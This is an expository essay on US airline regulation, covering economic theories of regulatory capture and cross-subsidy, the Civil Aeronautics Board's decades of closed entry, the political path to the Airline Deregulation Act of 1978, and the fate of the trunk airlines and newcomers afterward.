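The best-known alternative explanation is that regulation existed to benefit the airlines. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly in their interest. People now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with him, but Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in his 1971 paper.

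Stigler argued that an industry would want control of entry rather than money because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. The airlines had received $1.5 billion in airmail subsidies by 1968, but a company without a certificate could not claim any of it. He proposed that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and gave the Board's failure to license a single new trunk airline as an example.

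Passengers greatly outnumbered airlines, but each passenger had less reason to fight. The GAO estimated excess fares in 1974 at $1.5 billion, or roughly $9 per trunk airline boarding. Few people would study airline regulation, or choose their member of Congress, over $9 a flight. They also could not vote on fares separately from a politician's other positions. Each airline had far more at stake, and there were few enough airlines to organise.

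The trunks obtained closed entry and fought to keep it, as Stigler's theory predicts, but their profits were more modest than it predicts. Peltzman, an economist who extended the theory, expected regulation to make a company's earnings steadier, yet he listed airline shares among the riskiest in regulated industries.

Jordan thought that the Board protected producers, but imperfectly, and that this explained the low profits. To keep its gains, a cartel has to divide up the traffic as well as control prices. The Board never gave each airline a fixed share of the passengers on a route, so competition in service and higher payments to suppliers and staff used up much of the gain.

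Jordan's evidence on labour includes airlines without this protection. California Central was the only intrastate airline in California with unionised staff before 1965. Its mechanics went on strike for 37 days in the summer of 1953 and won a pay rise, but the airline had to compete with cheaper rivals and started bankruptcy proceedings the following January. Pacific Southwest had no union until 1971 and no strike until November 1973, after California had closed its main routes to newcomers. Jordan called this evidence, from only two airlines, far from conclusive. But trunk employees had little reason to fear an outcome like California Central's. If their company failed, another trunk would probably buy it, and under the Board's merger rules they would get a similar job or a substantial payment.

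Jordan's account is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both high and low profits would fit it. A better test is whether the airlines would have done worse in an open market. They evidently thought so, since they opposed one. Levine suggested that airline managers who could not survive competition would rather struggle on under the Board than go out of business.

Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, found a different weakness in the idea of capture. The theory could not predict whether the Board would favour the trunks or the local service airlines, which wanted different things. If the trunks had controlled the Board, they could have kept the small-town routes themselves. The Board's early limits on local airlines are consistent with protecting the trunks, but its later decisions to let local airlines serve trunk cities and compete on nonstop routes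 are not.

Stigler's theory can explain some of this. He expected small firms to do better under regulation than their size justified, because each had its own political supporters. The Board's habit of giving routes to the weaker trunks fits that well. But the theory does not explain why only small airlines already in the system could expect help, unless most of their political strength came from the towns they served, their shareholders and their employees.

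### Paying for small towns

Posner (1971) argued in *Taxation by Regulation* that neither of the usual theories explained why cross-subsidy was so common in regulated industries. A regulator trying to imitate a competitive market would not want it, and neither would one trying to make the companies rich. Posner compared the practice to taxation. Passengers on one route paid extra so that people on another could have flights, without Congress having to fund the service.

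An airline can use profits from busy routes to subsidize flights to small towns only if entry is closed. Suppose it earns $1 million more than its costs on a busy route and uses that to cover a $1 million loss on small-town flights. A newcomer that flies only the busy route can charge less because it has no such loss to cover. Once the newcomer has taken enough passengers, the first airline can no longer afford the small-town flights. Chakravorti and Spiegel describe the same reasoning in local telephone service, and suggest that the regulator might want fairness, universal service or the political support of the people who receive the subsidy.

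If the Board closed entry so that airlines could use profits from other routes to cover their losses in some towns, it would also have had to stop them from abandoning those towns and keeping the profits. The 1938 Act gave the Board the power to do this, but Levine reported that from about the mid-1960s it let the trunk airlines stop serving almost any city they wanted to leave. American stopped serving Joplin, Missouri, for example.

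After an initial round of withdrawals, the trunks gave up very few other cities. Levine argued that this was because most of the remaining small cities brought in more than it cost to add them to an existing network. When the Board proposed to give United's service in California's Central Valley and Oregon's Willamette Valley to Hughes Air West, United fought to keep it, which it would have been unlikely to do if those towns were losing it money.

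Levine found two exceptions, Elko and Ely in Nevada. United still served both towns, and Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee. Posner's theory predicts this kind of favour, but service to two small towns could hardly justify closing the country's main routes to new airlines.

Cross-subsidy was more important to the local service airlines than to the trunks. The local airlines' federal subsidy fell from about $30 a passenger in 1947 to less than $2 in 1974, and Rasenberger attributed part of the drop to the stronger routes that the Board had awarded them. A newcomer on those routes could have forced the government to pay more or accept fewer flights. The Board therefore had some reason to protect them, but much less reason to protect New York to Los Angeles, because the trunks could keep the profits from that route and were free to stop serving their small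 towns.

### A regulator with several groups to please

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, combined several of these ideas. His regulator wants political support and can get it from airlines by raising their profits or from passengers by lowering fares. Let *M* be the amount of support, *p* the fare and *π* the airlines' profits. The regulator should stop raising the fare when the support it would lose from passengers equals the support it would gain from the airlines:

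−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

At the fare that maximises the airlines' profit, dπ/dp is zero, so a small cut would barely reduce profits but would please passengers. The regulator can therefore gain support by setting the fare somewhat lower. Even a regulator that strongly favoured the airlines would allow them less profit than a private monopoly could earn.

Peltzman applied the same reasoning to different groups of passengers. A regulator gains support by sharing the savings from low-cost routes with passengers on high-cost ones, so it has to stop new airlines from offering low fares on the low-cost routes alone. It would want to do this even if no airline asked for protection. The theory is therefore consistent with modest airline profits, help for small towns and closed entry.

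Peltzman tested this by comparing profit margins on long and short flights. A monopolist would raise its margin with distance only up to about 600 miles, because cars and trains offered little competition beyond that. The regulator in Peltzman's theory would let margins keep rising, using money from longer flights to subsidize passengers on shorter ones. In 1968 margins did keep rising at the same rate beyond 600 miles. Keeler's cost estimates for 29 routes that year show that doubling the length of a flight reduced its cost per mile by about 16 percent. The fare per mile fell by only about 6 percent, so long-distance passengers received roughly a third of the saving.

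This is good evidence against simple profit maximisation, but not clear evidence of a political balance. The Board set fares largely by mileage, and the fares would have looked much the same if it had done so only because a mileage formula was convenient.

The test failed on data from 1974, when fares followed costs almost exactly. Over a few years, the Board had let fares on the shortest flights more than double while those on the longest rose by less than 30 percent. Peltzman admitted that his model did not explain the change. The change is also a problem for the idea that the Board kept entry closed to protect cross-subsidies. The Board had removed most of the extra profit on long flights, but it was still refusing to hear most applications for new routes.

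### Hearings without a plan

The Board's procedures could have kept new trunks out even if it had no hidden purpose. Louis Hector resigned from the Board in 1959 and sent President Eisenhower a long criticism of how it worked. According to Vietor, Hector complained that the Board had no rational criteria, changed its policies from case to case and wrote its justifications after deciding. A Board that worked like this might never consider whether the country needed another trunk. It would decide who should fly from Denver to Los Angeles, then who should fly from Chicago to Miami, and an airline with connecting routes would usually have the better case each time.

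Procedure explains a large part of the incumbents' advantage, but not all of it. If procedure had been the only obstacle, a patient and well-financed newcomer should eventually have won a trunk certificate, as the freight companies won theirs after more than three years. The Board also chose many of the procedures itself. When World Airways first proposed to fly across the country for $79, the Board put the application low on its list of cases to hear, then dismissed it under a rule that applications expired after three years without a hearing.

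Levine told another story that procedure does not easily explain. A Californian businessman named Pessis planned to fly passengers from Tijuana to Luxembourg under a Mexican licence for about half the normal economy fare. An unnamed Board official told *Aviation Week* that the flights were probably illegal and that the Board would ask the federal safety agency to stop them, but the agency saw no way to do so. The passengers cancelled after a second report that an armed marshal would force the aircraft down if it crossed the United States. This is weak evidence, because Levine was a critic telling a funny story in a lecture and the airline was international. But if his account is accurate, somebody at the Board was trying to keep out a competitor without a hearing.

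### Board members' contacts and careers

The idea of capture often includes a suspicion that airlines won over their regulators. Levine quotes an anonymous regulator on how this could happen. In the regulator's example, a man from Indianapolis who is used to attention because he was almost elected to Congress joins a commission in Washington. The only people there who have heard of him are charming, well-informed people from the industry, who treat him as important.

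Future jobs might have a similar effect. Posner noted that working for an agency often increased what a person could later earn in private business, and argued that this gave officials good reason to work hard, because a reputation for laziness would hurt their prospects. An official who hoped to work for an airline might also avoid annoying one, although airlines could have had reasons to hire a tough opponent. Peltzman said a fuller model might include jobs for former regulators, but left them out of his own.

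All of this is about regulators in general. Showing that personal ties kept newcomers out would require comparing the votes of Board members who later worked for airlines with the votes of those who did not, which Levine, Posner and Peltzman did not do. Their accounts are a reason to look for such influence at the Board, but they do not establish how much there was.

The clearest example of political connections in Levine's lecture is a case where they helped a competitor enter. The very well-connected owner of Trans Caribbean Airways persuaded the Board to grant the airline a route from New York to San Juan, and fares on the route immediately fell by half. Established airlines probably had more political connections than newcomers did, but connections could also help their competitors.

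### The case for the Board

The Board's defenders preferred to judge it by the airline system it had built. Rasenberger cited a study that Robert R. Nathan Associates, a consulting firm, had prepared for the local service airlines. It compared airlines with twelve other major industries from 1949 to 1974 and found that airline productivity had grown quickly and airline prices had been relatively stable. Between 1964 and 1974, air fares rose by 3.9 percent a year and consumer prices by 4.7 percent. Fares were also lower than in western Europe on routes of similar length and traffic.

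Rasenberger gave equal weight to national coverage. In 1975 the local airlines served 549 cities in the 48 contiguous states, and 249 of these had no other certificated airline. He thought this coverage was part of what Congress had wanted, because flights reduced the isolation of remote places and helped their economies. The Board had also let new kinds of airline prove themselves by experiment, which he considered wiser than rebuilding the whole system on an economic theory.

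His strongest argument was that an open market might end up with fewer airlines. An airline with a large network could use its connecting passengers to outlast a small competitor. The need for Board approval had helped prevent several large mergers, including one between American and Eastern. Almost anybody could become an air freight forwarder, a company that arranged shipments on other companies' aircraft, yet the four largest of the 249 forwarders had half the business.

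Levine replied that the electronic calculator industry had improved faster than the airlines without any regulation, and that any industry with a new and rapidly improving technology was likely to grow and cut its prices. Rasenberger accepted that better engines and aircraft deserved much of the credit. The comparison with consumer prices also doesn't show whether fares would have fallen further with more competition. The low fares in California suggest that they would have. Western Europe is a weak comparison because governments there owned or protected most of the airlines.

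The critics could point to commuter airlines, which served many small towns without a subsidy or protection from competitors. Rasenberger thought these airlines were too unreliable. Of the 152 registered in fiscal 1972, only 73 were still registered in 1974. But 72 new ones had started in the meantime, so towns had almost as many to choose from. His argument about fares was stronger. Only two of 18 leading commuter markets had fares below the Board's coach formula. Free entry had not made those flights cheap, although the limit on aircraft size may have been partly responsible.

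Nobody could settle the argument about concentration while the market was closed, but that argument does not justify the Board's refusal to admit new trunk airlines. Rasenberger himself reported that five airlines flew almost 70 percent of domestic passenger-miles, which he called excessive. Blocking a merger between two large airlines kept a competitor in the market, and licensing a sound newcomer would have added one.

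### What the reversal showed

In his 1976 lecture Levine also predicted that Congress would probably not open the industry, because the airlines, the aircraft makers, the regulators and many members of Congress all had too much to lose. The White House (1975) had just proposed a bill, arguing that the existing system protected "industry interests instead of the public interest", but Levine did not expect it to get far. His forecast was a reasonable application of the capture theory, but within three years the Board had started letting in competitors and Congress had voted to abolish most of its powers.

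By 1981 Levine thought the theories themselves needed revising. A well-organised industry had lost to a large and scattered group of passengers, many of whom rarely flew, and the Board had supported a law that would reduce its own power and eventually close it. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Board in 1977 and 1978, was a professor with a secure job to return to, which might explain the Board's support. But John Robson and Marvin Cohen, the chairmen before and after him, had been practising lawyers, and the Board's career staff came to support the change after initial doubts.

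Economists' research may have made the difference by showing people what the system was costing them. *What caused airline deregulation* discusses the view that economists deserve a significant share of the credit. Levine thought the low fares in California and Texas were probably essential, because they gave sceptics something more concrete than a theory. This only partly contradicts Stigler. If passengers lose out because learning about a policy takes more effort than it is worth to them, information that is simple and easy to get should weaken the industry's advantage. But Stigler had not predicted that such information would be enough to overcome the airlines' opposition.

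The evidence is also mixed for Peltzman's theory that regulators protect companies more in bad times and passengers more in good ones. The theory fits the early 1970s, when the trunks' earnings were poor and the Board imposed a moratorium on new routes and approved joint flight cuts. It fits less well with Robson's proposals for more competition, which he began making in 1975, before the profitable years at the end of the decade.

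The Board began to admit more competition before Congress changed the wording of the 1938 law, and it used the same kinds of hearing to do so. This reversal is hardest to reconcile with the idea that the Board had only been doing its duty. The old law and procedures had made refusal easier but had not required it.

### A law for the airlines or an agency won over

The Board was friendly to the airlines from the start. According to Levine, a lawyer for the Air Transport Association drafted the legislation, and in its first months the new agency was already promising to protect airlines from dangerous competition. This history doesn't fit the version of capture that political scientists developed in the 1950s, in which Congress creates an agency to control an industry and the industry gradually takes it over. Posner asked why an industry strong enough to do that would not have stopped Congress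 from creating the agency, or obtained a friendly one to begin with.

Congress did not necessarily intend a permanent ban. Levine found many statements in the debates that, like McCarran's, treated new airlines as possible and put the public first. Such statements can be insincere, but Levine had once tried to read the debates as cover for a cartel, with little success. Rasenberger noted that the D.C. Circuit also found room for competition in the Act, ruling in 1975 that the Board had to license competing airlines where there was enough traffic. The airlines had obtained a law that gave them a large advantage over newcomers, and the Board's own decisions then kept new trunk airlines out for forty years.

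The Board probably did not need bribes or promises of jobs to keep entry closed. It was responsible for the health of the airlines it had already licensed and dealt with them constantly. People would blame it if one of them collapsed, but passengers could not easily blame it for the lack of cheap flights that a rejected company would have offered. Kahn (1979) reached a harsher conclusion in *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*, agreeing with Stigler and Posner that regulated monopoly gave officials an irresistible opportunity to use prices to redistribute income.

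Congress shares the responsibility. Posner suggested that legislators watch an agency closely when they create it, then pay less attention as other business comes up. That may explain why the Board could refuse newcomers for so long without having to defend the overall result. But Congress re-enacted the Board's economic powers in 1958 with hardly any changes, and in 1962 it stopped the supplemental airlines from selling individual tickets. These actions gave the Board good reason to think that Congress approved of what it was doing.

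## How the entry barrier was removed, 1974 to 1978

Nearly two decades before 1974, a House Judiciary Committee report had urged opening the airline industry to as much competition as was practicable. Later studies repeated the advice without effect. The journalist Louis Kohlmeier recounted this history in an article that MacAvoy (1975), a member of President Ford's Council of Economic Advisers, sent to the White House counsel. A lawyer who had worked for the Board told Kohlmeier that the latest plan would go "down the drain" too. Kohlmeier was less sure, because the Board had offended many members of Congress.

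### Timm's Board and the Kennedy hearings

Robert Timm, whom President Nixon had made chairman, caused much of the offence. Under Timm the Board raised fares, restricted charter flights and stopped awarding new routes. Timm also accepted what Kohlmeier called extraordinary airline hospitality in Florida, Bermuda and Europe. Some airlines had made illegal contributions to Nixon's campaign and given jobs to aides who left the White House. Senator Howard Cannon was angry about the charter rules, a House committee chairman investigated Timm, and a group of 25 House members repeatedly petitioned the Board to refuse fare increases.

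In February 1975, Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee on administrative procedure opened hearings on the Board. Its counsel was Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor on leave who later became a Supreme Court justice. John Barnum, then acting secretary of transportation, was the first executive branch witness to support deregulation. He described the preparations in a talk published by FindLaw as *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago* (1998). Senator Howard Cannon's aviation subcommittee usually handled the subject, but Cannon distrusted deregulation, and the administration wanted a friendlier audience. President Ford worried about offending Cannon, an old friend, so he had to approve Barnum's appearance himself. The night before, Barnum and Breyer wrote both Kennedy's questions and Barnum's answers. When Kennedy started to quibble with one of the answers, Breyer poked him and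 whispered that it was the right answer and that he should ask the next question.

The hearings were therefore partly a performance, but they also forced the airlines to defend their claims with evidence. In *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation* (1976), Kennedy counted ten days of testimony, 72 witnesses and long questionnaires to the Board and each airline. The airlines told the subcommittee that high fares on busy routes paid for flights to small towns. In *Competition in the Airlines*, a late 1977 debate with Casey and others over the bills then before Congress, Kennedy said that the subcommittee had asked which routes were paying for which others and had received no credible answer. He said its investigators then went through several airlines' books and found no significant cross-subsidy. Kennedy was promoting his own bill, but his account fits Levine's observation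 that the trunks were free to leave most small cities and chose to stay.

### The Board changes sides

Ford replaced Timm with John Robson in early 1975. According to Kohlmeier, the Board then began to award routes to competing trunks, loosen its charter rules and refuse fare increases, with only Timm, still a member, dissenting. The *Report of the CAB Special Staff on Regulatory Reform* (1975), written by a group of the Board's own employees, concluded that regulation did more harm than good and recommended that Congress remove much of it.

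This mattered politically because a regulator normally defends its own powers. The Interstate Commerce Commission was leading the opposition to Ford's railway proposals at the time. The airlines could not count on the same help from the Board, which by 1977 was recommending a change in the law. Robson supported the change because he thought two airlines sharing a route had no incentive to compete on price while nobody else could join them without years of hearings.

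Ford approved an airline bill on October 8, 1975. The memoranda and draft in the White House's *Airline Regulatory Reform Legislation* (1975) show that the bill was cautious about entry. Besides setting deadlines for decisions, the draft would have let any fit airline fly between two cities that had no nonstop service from a certificated airline. Operators of aircraft with fewer than 56 seats would have needed no certificate. A newcomer would still have had to pass the necessity test to fly a route such as New York to Los Angeles, though from 1978 it could have bought or leased the right from an airline that held it.

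The White House spread the changes over five years to answer the charge that reform would cause chaos, and it expected none of them to take effect before 1977. The officials who drafted the bill thought it would attract more public interest than their railway and trucking bills, because many voters bought airline tickets. They seem to have been right. Three weeks after the announcement, MacAvoy sent the counsel favourable coverage from eleven publications, though he was collecting only favourable pieces. Congress did not pass the bill, but several of its ideas reappeared in the 1978 Act.

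### Freight first

Congress opened the freight business before the passenger business. After the Board refused to let Federal Express use larger aircraft, the company's founder, Fred Smith, organised a postcard campaign to Congress. At a House hearing in 1976, Barnum hoped to go further and support free entry for all cargo airlines. The White House would let him only if Flying Tiger, then the largest cargo airline and politically powerful, agreed. He met its executives at a Washington hotel the night before the hearing and failed to persuade them, so he had to hedge his testimony.

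The cargo law that President Carter signed on November 9, 1977, resolved the problem by giving existing operators a head start. They could immediately fly freight almost anywhere in the country and charge more or less what they liked. Other companies had to wait a year and then had to show only that they were fit, willing and able. Congress had dropped the necessity test for part of the industry, but gave existing airlines another grandfather clause. Barnum noted that Flying Tiger and Federal Express both made a lot of money under the new law.

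### Looser entry under the old statute

The Board had more freedom to admit competitors under the old Act than it had generally used, as a court had recently made plain in a case Continental brought over flights between Denver and San Diego. Leventhal's opinion in *Continental Air Lines, Inc* records that the Board had rejected its own judge's recommendation to license competing nonstop service, and that the Justice Department joined the case to urge reversal. Continental got the route after eight years. It was already a trunk airline, but the argument for competition could also help a new company.

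The Board loosened its control of fares before it opened the industry to new airlines. In January 1975 it suspended discount fares proposed by American, TWA and United, but by 1977 American was selling "super-saver" tickets at 45 percent below its normal fare. American's president, Albert Casey, said this proved that airlines could cut prices without a new law. The tickets did carry restrictions, and Kennedy joked that a passenger had to leave on a particular Friday in a green tie to qualify. An airline could also withdraw its discounts if no newcomer was there to undercut it. The discounts made the old system more bearable for some passengers but did not change which airlines could fly.

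Alfred Kahn, whom Carter appointed chairman in 1977, tackled entry more directly. The Board had usually picked one or two airlines for each route and expected them to fly it. It now began to give "permissive" awards to several applicants at once, which allowed them to fly the route but did not require them to. This removed much of the work that had made route cases slow. If the Board licensed every qualified applicant, it no longer had to decide which had the best connecting flights, and no applicant could complain that an award to a rival had shut it out. The Board also did not need to predict exactly how many airlines a route could support, because each airline would decide, at its own financial risk, whether the service would be profitable.

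The Board proposed this approach in a 1978 case on new service at Oakland, where local authorities had supported World Airways' application two years earlier. It was also considering low-fare flights between California and Nevada. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Order Regarding California-Nevada Low-Fare Route Proceeding* (1978) lists American and Air California, an intrastate airline, among the applicants.

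### The first new certificates

The Chicago Midway case ended the freeze. Midway had once been Chicago's main airport, but in July 1977 it had only two scheduled flights a day, both Delta's, while the trunks used O'Hare. The city and the Illinois members of Congress wanted to revive it. Three men with airline and consulting experience founded Midway Airlines in October 1976 to fly from the airport to six cities. Two months later Southwest formed a subsidiary to serve six cities from the same airport.

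Southwest Airlines says it proposed to use nine Boeing 737s and charge $25 off-peak and $40 at other times, with fares up to 53 percent below the existing ones. The Board began hearings on January 31, 1978, and gave final approval on July 14, though other accounts date the ruling to August. Even if the later date is correct, the Board took about seven months from the start of the hearings, far less time than in most of its earlier route cases.

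Once Midway Airlines expected to win, it asked the Board for protection from other newcomers, though it was a newcomer itself. It argued that it deserved the airport to itself for a time because the low-fare plan was its own idea. The Board replied that Southwest might have been the real innovator and seemed likely to have lower costs. It gave all six routes to Midway, to Southwest's subsidiary and to North Central, a local service airline, and gave Northwest and Delta the ones they had requested.

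The Board certificated new airlines before Carter signed the 1978 Act on October 24. It ended the freeze that summer under the original necessity test, a few weeks short of forty years after the 1938 law took effect. Neither company was a trunk in the traditional sense, and six routes from one airport were not a national network. But both could compete with the trunks from their first day, using full-sized jets and without the mandatory stops the Board had imposed on the early local service airlines. Neither had flown by the time of the Act. Southwest postponed its plans on August 11, and Midway Airlines did not start until November 1979.

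Opponents of a new law could cite the Board's change of policy as an argument against one. Edwin Colodny, the president of Allegheny, said in the 1977 debate that the statute was sound and that the Board had administered it badly. Barnum called this a diversion. He thought the old wording, the court precedents and the Board's bureaucracy all limited what Robson and Kahn could do. The Midway decision suggests that those limits were looser than he believed. But Timm and Kahn had run the Board under the same statute a few years apart, with nearly opposite results, so investors in a new airline had little reason to trust a policy that the next chairman might reverse.

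### What the opponents feared

Most airlines still wanted to keep the old system. Colodny mainly objected that competition would end the cross-subsidy from busy routes and raise fares on many quiet ones. He also predicted that a few large airlines would end up with most of the industry, an argument Rasenberger had made two years earlier.

Casey was more concerned about money for aircraft. He said American needed $2.5 billion over eight years for replacements and growth, plus $1.4 billion to meet new noise rules. He also said the five insurance companies that had once financed most American airliners would not lend while the law was uncertain. The certificates that airlines had borrowed against would be worth little if anybody could fly the same routes. Airports were worried too, because they needed long airline leases to sell their bonds. Casey's directors had recently questioned a $46 million,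 twenty-year lease because they could not be sure American would still be serving the city.

Robson answered that hardly any private investment had gone into airlines between 1969 and about 1975, under the system Casey was defending. Robson had the stronger argument, since the Board's protection had plainly not made most airlines attractive to investors. Casey's point about uncertainty was sound, but it also meant that delaying the bills would not by itself give the airlines what they needed. Casey himself said the most important thing was to pass some legislation.

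Casey also warned that competition would waste at least a billion gallons of fuel in its first year, because more airlines would fly the same routes. Lamar Muse, then Southwest's president, replied that any sensible company entering a route would cut the fare to attract people who had been driving, rather than charge the existing fare and split the same passengers. By his figures, a car used 20 gallons for an average Southwest trip, and one aircraft seat used 6.5. His comparison assumes that each passenger would have driven alone and that the seat is occupied.

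Small cities had the most obvious reason to worry about losing service. The Air Transport Association told Kennedy's subcommittee that his proposals would eliminate 272 nonstop trunk routes and 826 subsidised routes flown by regional airlines, and put another 1,267 at risk. It predicted that federal subsidies would rise from $70 million a year to more than $1 billion. Kennedy replied that a third of the communities with certificated service had already lost it under regulation in the previous fifteen years, and that unsubsidised commuter airlines had taken over service to about two-thirds of them. Colodny thought this was unfair to the Board, because half of the cities dropped between 1962 and 1976 had had fewer than five passengers a day.

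The Air Line Pilots Association opposed Ford's bill as soon as he announced it. Unions expected lower fares to put pressure on wages and feared that new airlines would hire non-union staff. They and other opponents also argued that airlines short of money would spend less on maintenance. Barnum admitted that he found this hard to answer in advance. He replied, without giving evidence, that he trusted people in aviation to put safety ahead of their employers' profits.

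### Why the incumbents lost

The airlines were defending high fares at a time of rapid inflation. Fuel prices had jumped in 1973 and 1974, the airlines lost about $100 million in 1974, and passengers were paying more to fly in half-empty aircraft. During the fuel crisis the Board had again let airlines agree to cut flights, and by 1975 these agreements covered 29 percent of the three largest airlines' traffic. The trunks were also unhappy, because they could not raise fares quickly enough to keep up with their costs. In an account preserved on FindLaw, Barnum recalled that Congress was about to spend billions of dollars rescuing the Penn Central and five other bankrupt railways, whose collapse he blamed largely on similar regulation. He said influential members wanted to avoid "a Penn Central with wings".

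Intrastate fares gave politicians a comparison that voters could understand without following an argument about load factors. By 1977 they could add Florida to the examples from California and Texas. Air Florida charged $18 between Miami and Orlando, where the Board's fare was $36. An interstate flight of about the same distance, from Boston to New York, cost $37.

Congress also had some reason to discount the Air Transport Association's forecast about small cities, because an earlier warning from the association had proved wrong. In 1974 Congress considered a bill to relax the rules for package holidays on charter flights, which then required three stops and a price of at least 110 percent of the published air fare. Paul Ignatius, the association's president, testified that the bill would be "the beginning of the end" of the existing airline system. The bill failed, but the Board allowed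 one-stop packages anyway, and the harm he predicted did not follow. Cannon remarked in 1976 that United had benefited most.

The supporters of reform had little else in common. Liberal Democrats such as Kennedy supported it as a consumer issue, and conservatives in both parties wanted to reduce government control of business. Consumer groups and freight shippers joined them. Ford and Carter both backed reform, so the change of president in 1977 did not stop it. Cannon, who had been suspicious in 1975, introduced the Senate bill that became law. The Senate passed it by 83 votes to 9 in April 1978, and the House passed its version by 363 to 8 in September.

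Margins that wide suggest that the airlines' opposition had weakened by the end. Barnum remembered most of them as violently opposed, above all American, Allegheny, Eastern, TWA and Delta. But Robert Six of Continental supported reform early, and Pan American came to support it because it wanted the domestic routes it had never been able to get. Northwest had less reason to worry because it broke even with 43 percent of its seats full, while United needed 59 percent. Even United eventually became less hostile. The Board had protected all these airlines, but some did not expect to lose from competition.

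### The entry provisions of the 1978 Act

The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* kept the necessity test for three more years but changed it to favor applicants. Under the old law, the Board had to find that the public convenience and necessity "required" a new domestic service. Under the new one, the service only had to be "consistent with" them. The applicant still had to prove that it was fit, but opponents now had to prove that its service would be inconsistent with the public interest, so the applicant would win if the evidence on that question left the Board undecided.

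The Act also opened routes that airlines had the right to fly but were not using. Suppose American held a certificate to fly nonstop between two cities but left the route to United. If American flew fewer than five round trips a week for most of a six-month period, the first company to apply within the next thirty days could take up the route. The applicant had to certify that its aircraft met the safety rules and that it could comply with the Board's regulations. The Board then had fifteen days to issue the certificate. If two or more other airlines already flew the route, the Board had sixty days and could refuse, but the law presumed that the new service was acceptable. American could block the application by promising to start flights within thirty days and continue them for thirteen weeks, but it could use this defence only once on each route.

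Automatic entry attracted more attention but did less for new companies. In January of 1979, 1980 and 1981, each qualifying airline could choose one new nonstop route, and the Board had to grant it within sixty days unless the airline was unfit. An airline qualified if it had held a certificate throughout the previous year and carried passengers under it, or if it was an intrastate airline of a certain size, so a company that had not yet flown could not take part. Each airline could also protect one of its own routes from automatic entry each year by giving notice on the first business day.

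Congress set deadlines for ordinary applications. The Board had ninety days to dismiss an application on its merits, set it for a hearing or start a simpler procedure based on written evidence. If it chose a hearing, the judge had 150 days to reach an initial decision, and the Board had another ninety to make the final one. The whole process could take about eleven months, with limited extensions. If the Board missed the last deadline in a domestic case, the judge's decision took effect. Ford's bill would have gone further and given the applicant its certificate automatically, but the final version still prevented the Board from defeating an application by not acting on it.

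Airlines could now cut fares to as low as half the standard level without the Board's approval, unless the cut was predatory, so a newcomer could use its lower costs to attract passengers. Congress also raised the limit for commuter aircraft from 30 seats to 55. It barred states from regulating the fares, routes or services of interstate airlines, so states could not rebuild the old controls.

The bills that Kennedy and Casey argued about in 1977 would have reformed the Board, and Casey complained that it would need more staff. The final Act set dates for ending its powers instead:

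| Date | Change for domestic passenger flights |
|---|---|
| December 31, 1981 | The necessity test and the Board's power to name routes end |
| January 1, 1983 | Control of fares ends, and control of mergers moves to the Department of Justice |
| January 1, 1985 | The Board closes, and other departments take over its remaining duties |

Congress kept the fitness test and required airlines to continue meeting it after they received their certificates. For international routes, it also kept the necessity test and the instruction to allow competition only "to the extent necessary".

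### What the opponents won

Small cities gained the most from the bargaining. For ten years, the government guaranteed basic air service to every place named on an airline's certificate when the Act passed. In most states this meant at least two round trips a day, five days a week, or the 1977 level if that was lower. An airline that wanted to leave had to give notice. If no other airline replaced it, the Board could make it stay for thirty days at a time and would generally pay its losses. Congress openly subsidized these flights, which weakened the argument that closed entry was needed to fund them.

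If an airline laid off a worker it had employed when the Act passed, other airlines that already held certificates had to offer that person a suitable vacancy before hiring anyone new. This duty lasted ten years and did not apply to airlines certificated later. Congress also authorised monthly payments and moving expenses for workers who lost their jobs or pay in qualifying cases, but it would have to vote the money separately. The unions benefited more immediately from the Act's cancellation of the agreements under which airlines compensated one another during strikes. Any new agreement could not pay anything for the first thirty days of a strike, and the airlines had to accept binding arbitration if the strikers asked for it.

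To address the safety objection, Congress ordered the secretary of transportation to report every year on whether the Act was affecting accidents, inspections and staffing. It gave the trunk airlines a slower timetable for deregulation, let them protect one route a year, and allowed them one chance to revive each route they had neglected.

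## New airlines, mergers and fares after 1978

The first serious competition for the trunks came from airlines that already had certificates. Local service airlines could now fly their passengers the whole way instead of handing them over to the trunks. The trunks also moved onto one another's routes. World Airways finally began cheap scheduled flights across the country, but Kahn suspected that Eastern, which had mostly flown north and south, did more to start the price wars on those routes.

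The trunks had operating losses of $230 million in 1980 and $544 million in 1981. Kahn mainly blamed a recession and a doubling of fuel prices. But the local service airlines faced the same recession and fuel prices and made operating profits of $160 million and $177 million in those years, so part of the trunks' losses must have come from competition.

Many new companies also entered, and most of them failed. *Why Did Airline Deregulation Produce Today's Industry Structure?* (Dikeman and Cash, 1993), a critical study by two army officers, counted fourteen airlines started since 1978, one of which was still flying. It also counted more than 150 bankruptcies, so the fourteen must leave out most of the small operators. *The Financial Performance of the Airline Industry Post-Deregulation* (Dempsey, 2008) put the number of bankruptcies at more than 170 and reported that most of the companies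 had closed for good. The failure rate was about the same as among California's low-fare intrastate airlines before 1965.

The old trunks did not do much better. Only three of the ten still exist, and all three have been through bankruptcy.

| Trunk in 1978 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| American | Still flying; bankruptcy in 2011 |
| Braniff | Shut down, 1982 |
| Continental | Merged into United, 2010 |
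| Delta | Still flying; bankruptcy in 2005 |
| Eastern | Shut down, 1991 |
| National | Merged into Pan American, 1980 |
| Northwest | Merged into Delta, 2008 |
| TWA | Merged into American, 2001 |
| United | Still flying; bankruptcy in 2002 |
| Western | Merged into Delta, 1987 |

Pan American bought National for its domestic routes and shut down in 1991.

### People Express

Donald Burr and several colleagues left Texas International, a former local service airline run by Frank Lorenzo, to start People Express. Its first flights left Newark on April 30, 1981, for Buffalo, Columbus and Norfolk, according to Airways' *4/30/1981*. Before deregulation, the Board would probably have taken years to decide whether those cities needed another airline.

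People Express set up in an abandoned terminal at Newark because the space was cheap. Passengers paid $3 to check a bag and 50 cents for a cup of coffee, and a seat to Buffalo cost as little as $19. Pilots and flight attendants helped with the luggage, and every employee owned shares. Taylor (1986) reported in *The Rise and Fall of People Express* that the airline filled about three-quarters of the seats on its early routes. The company lost very little in its first year and made $10 million in 1983.

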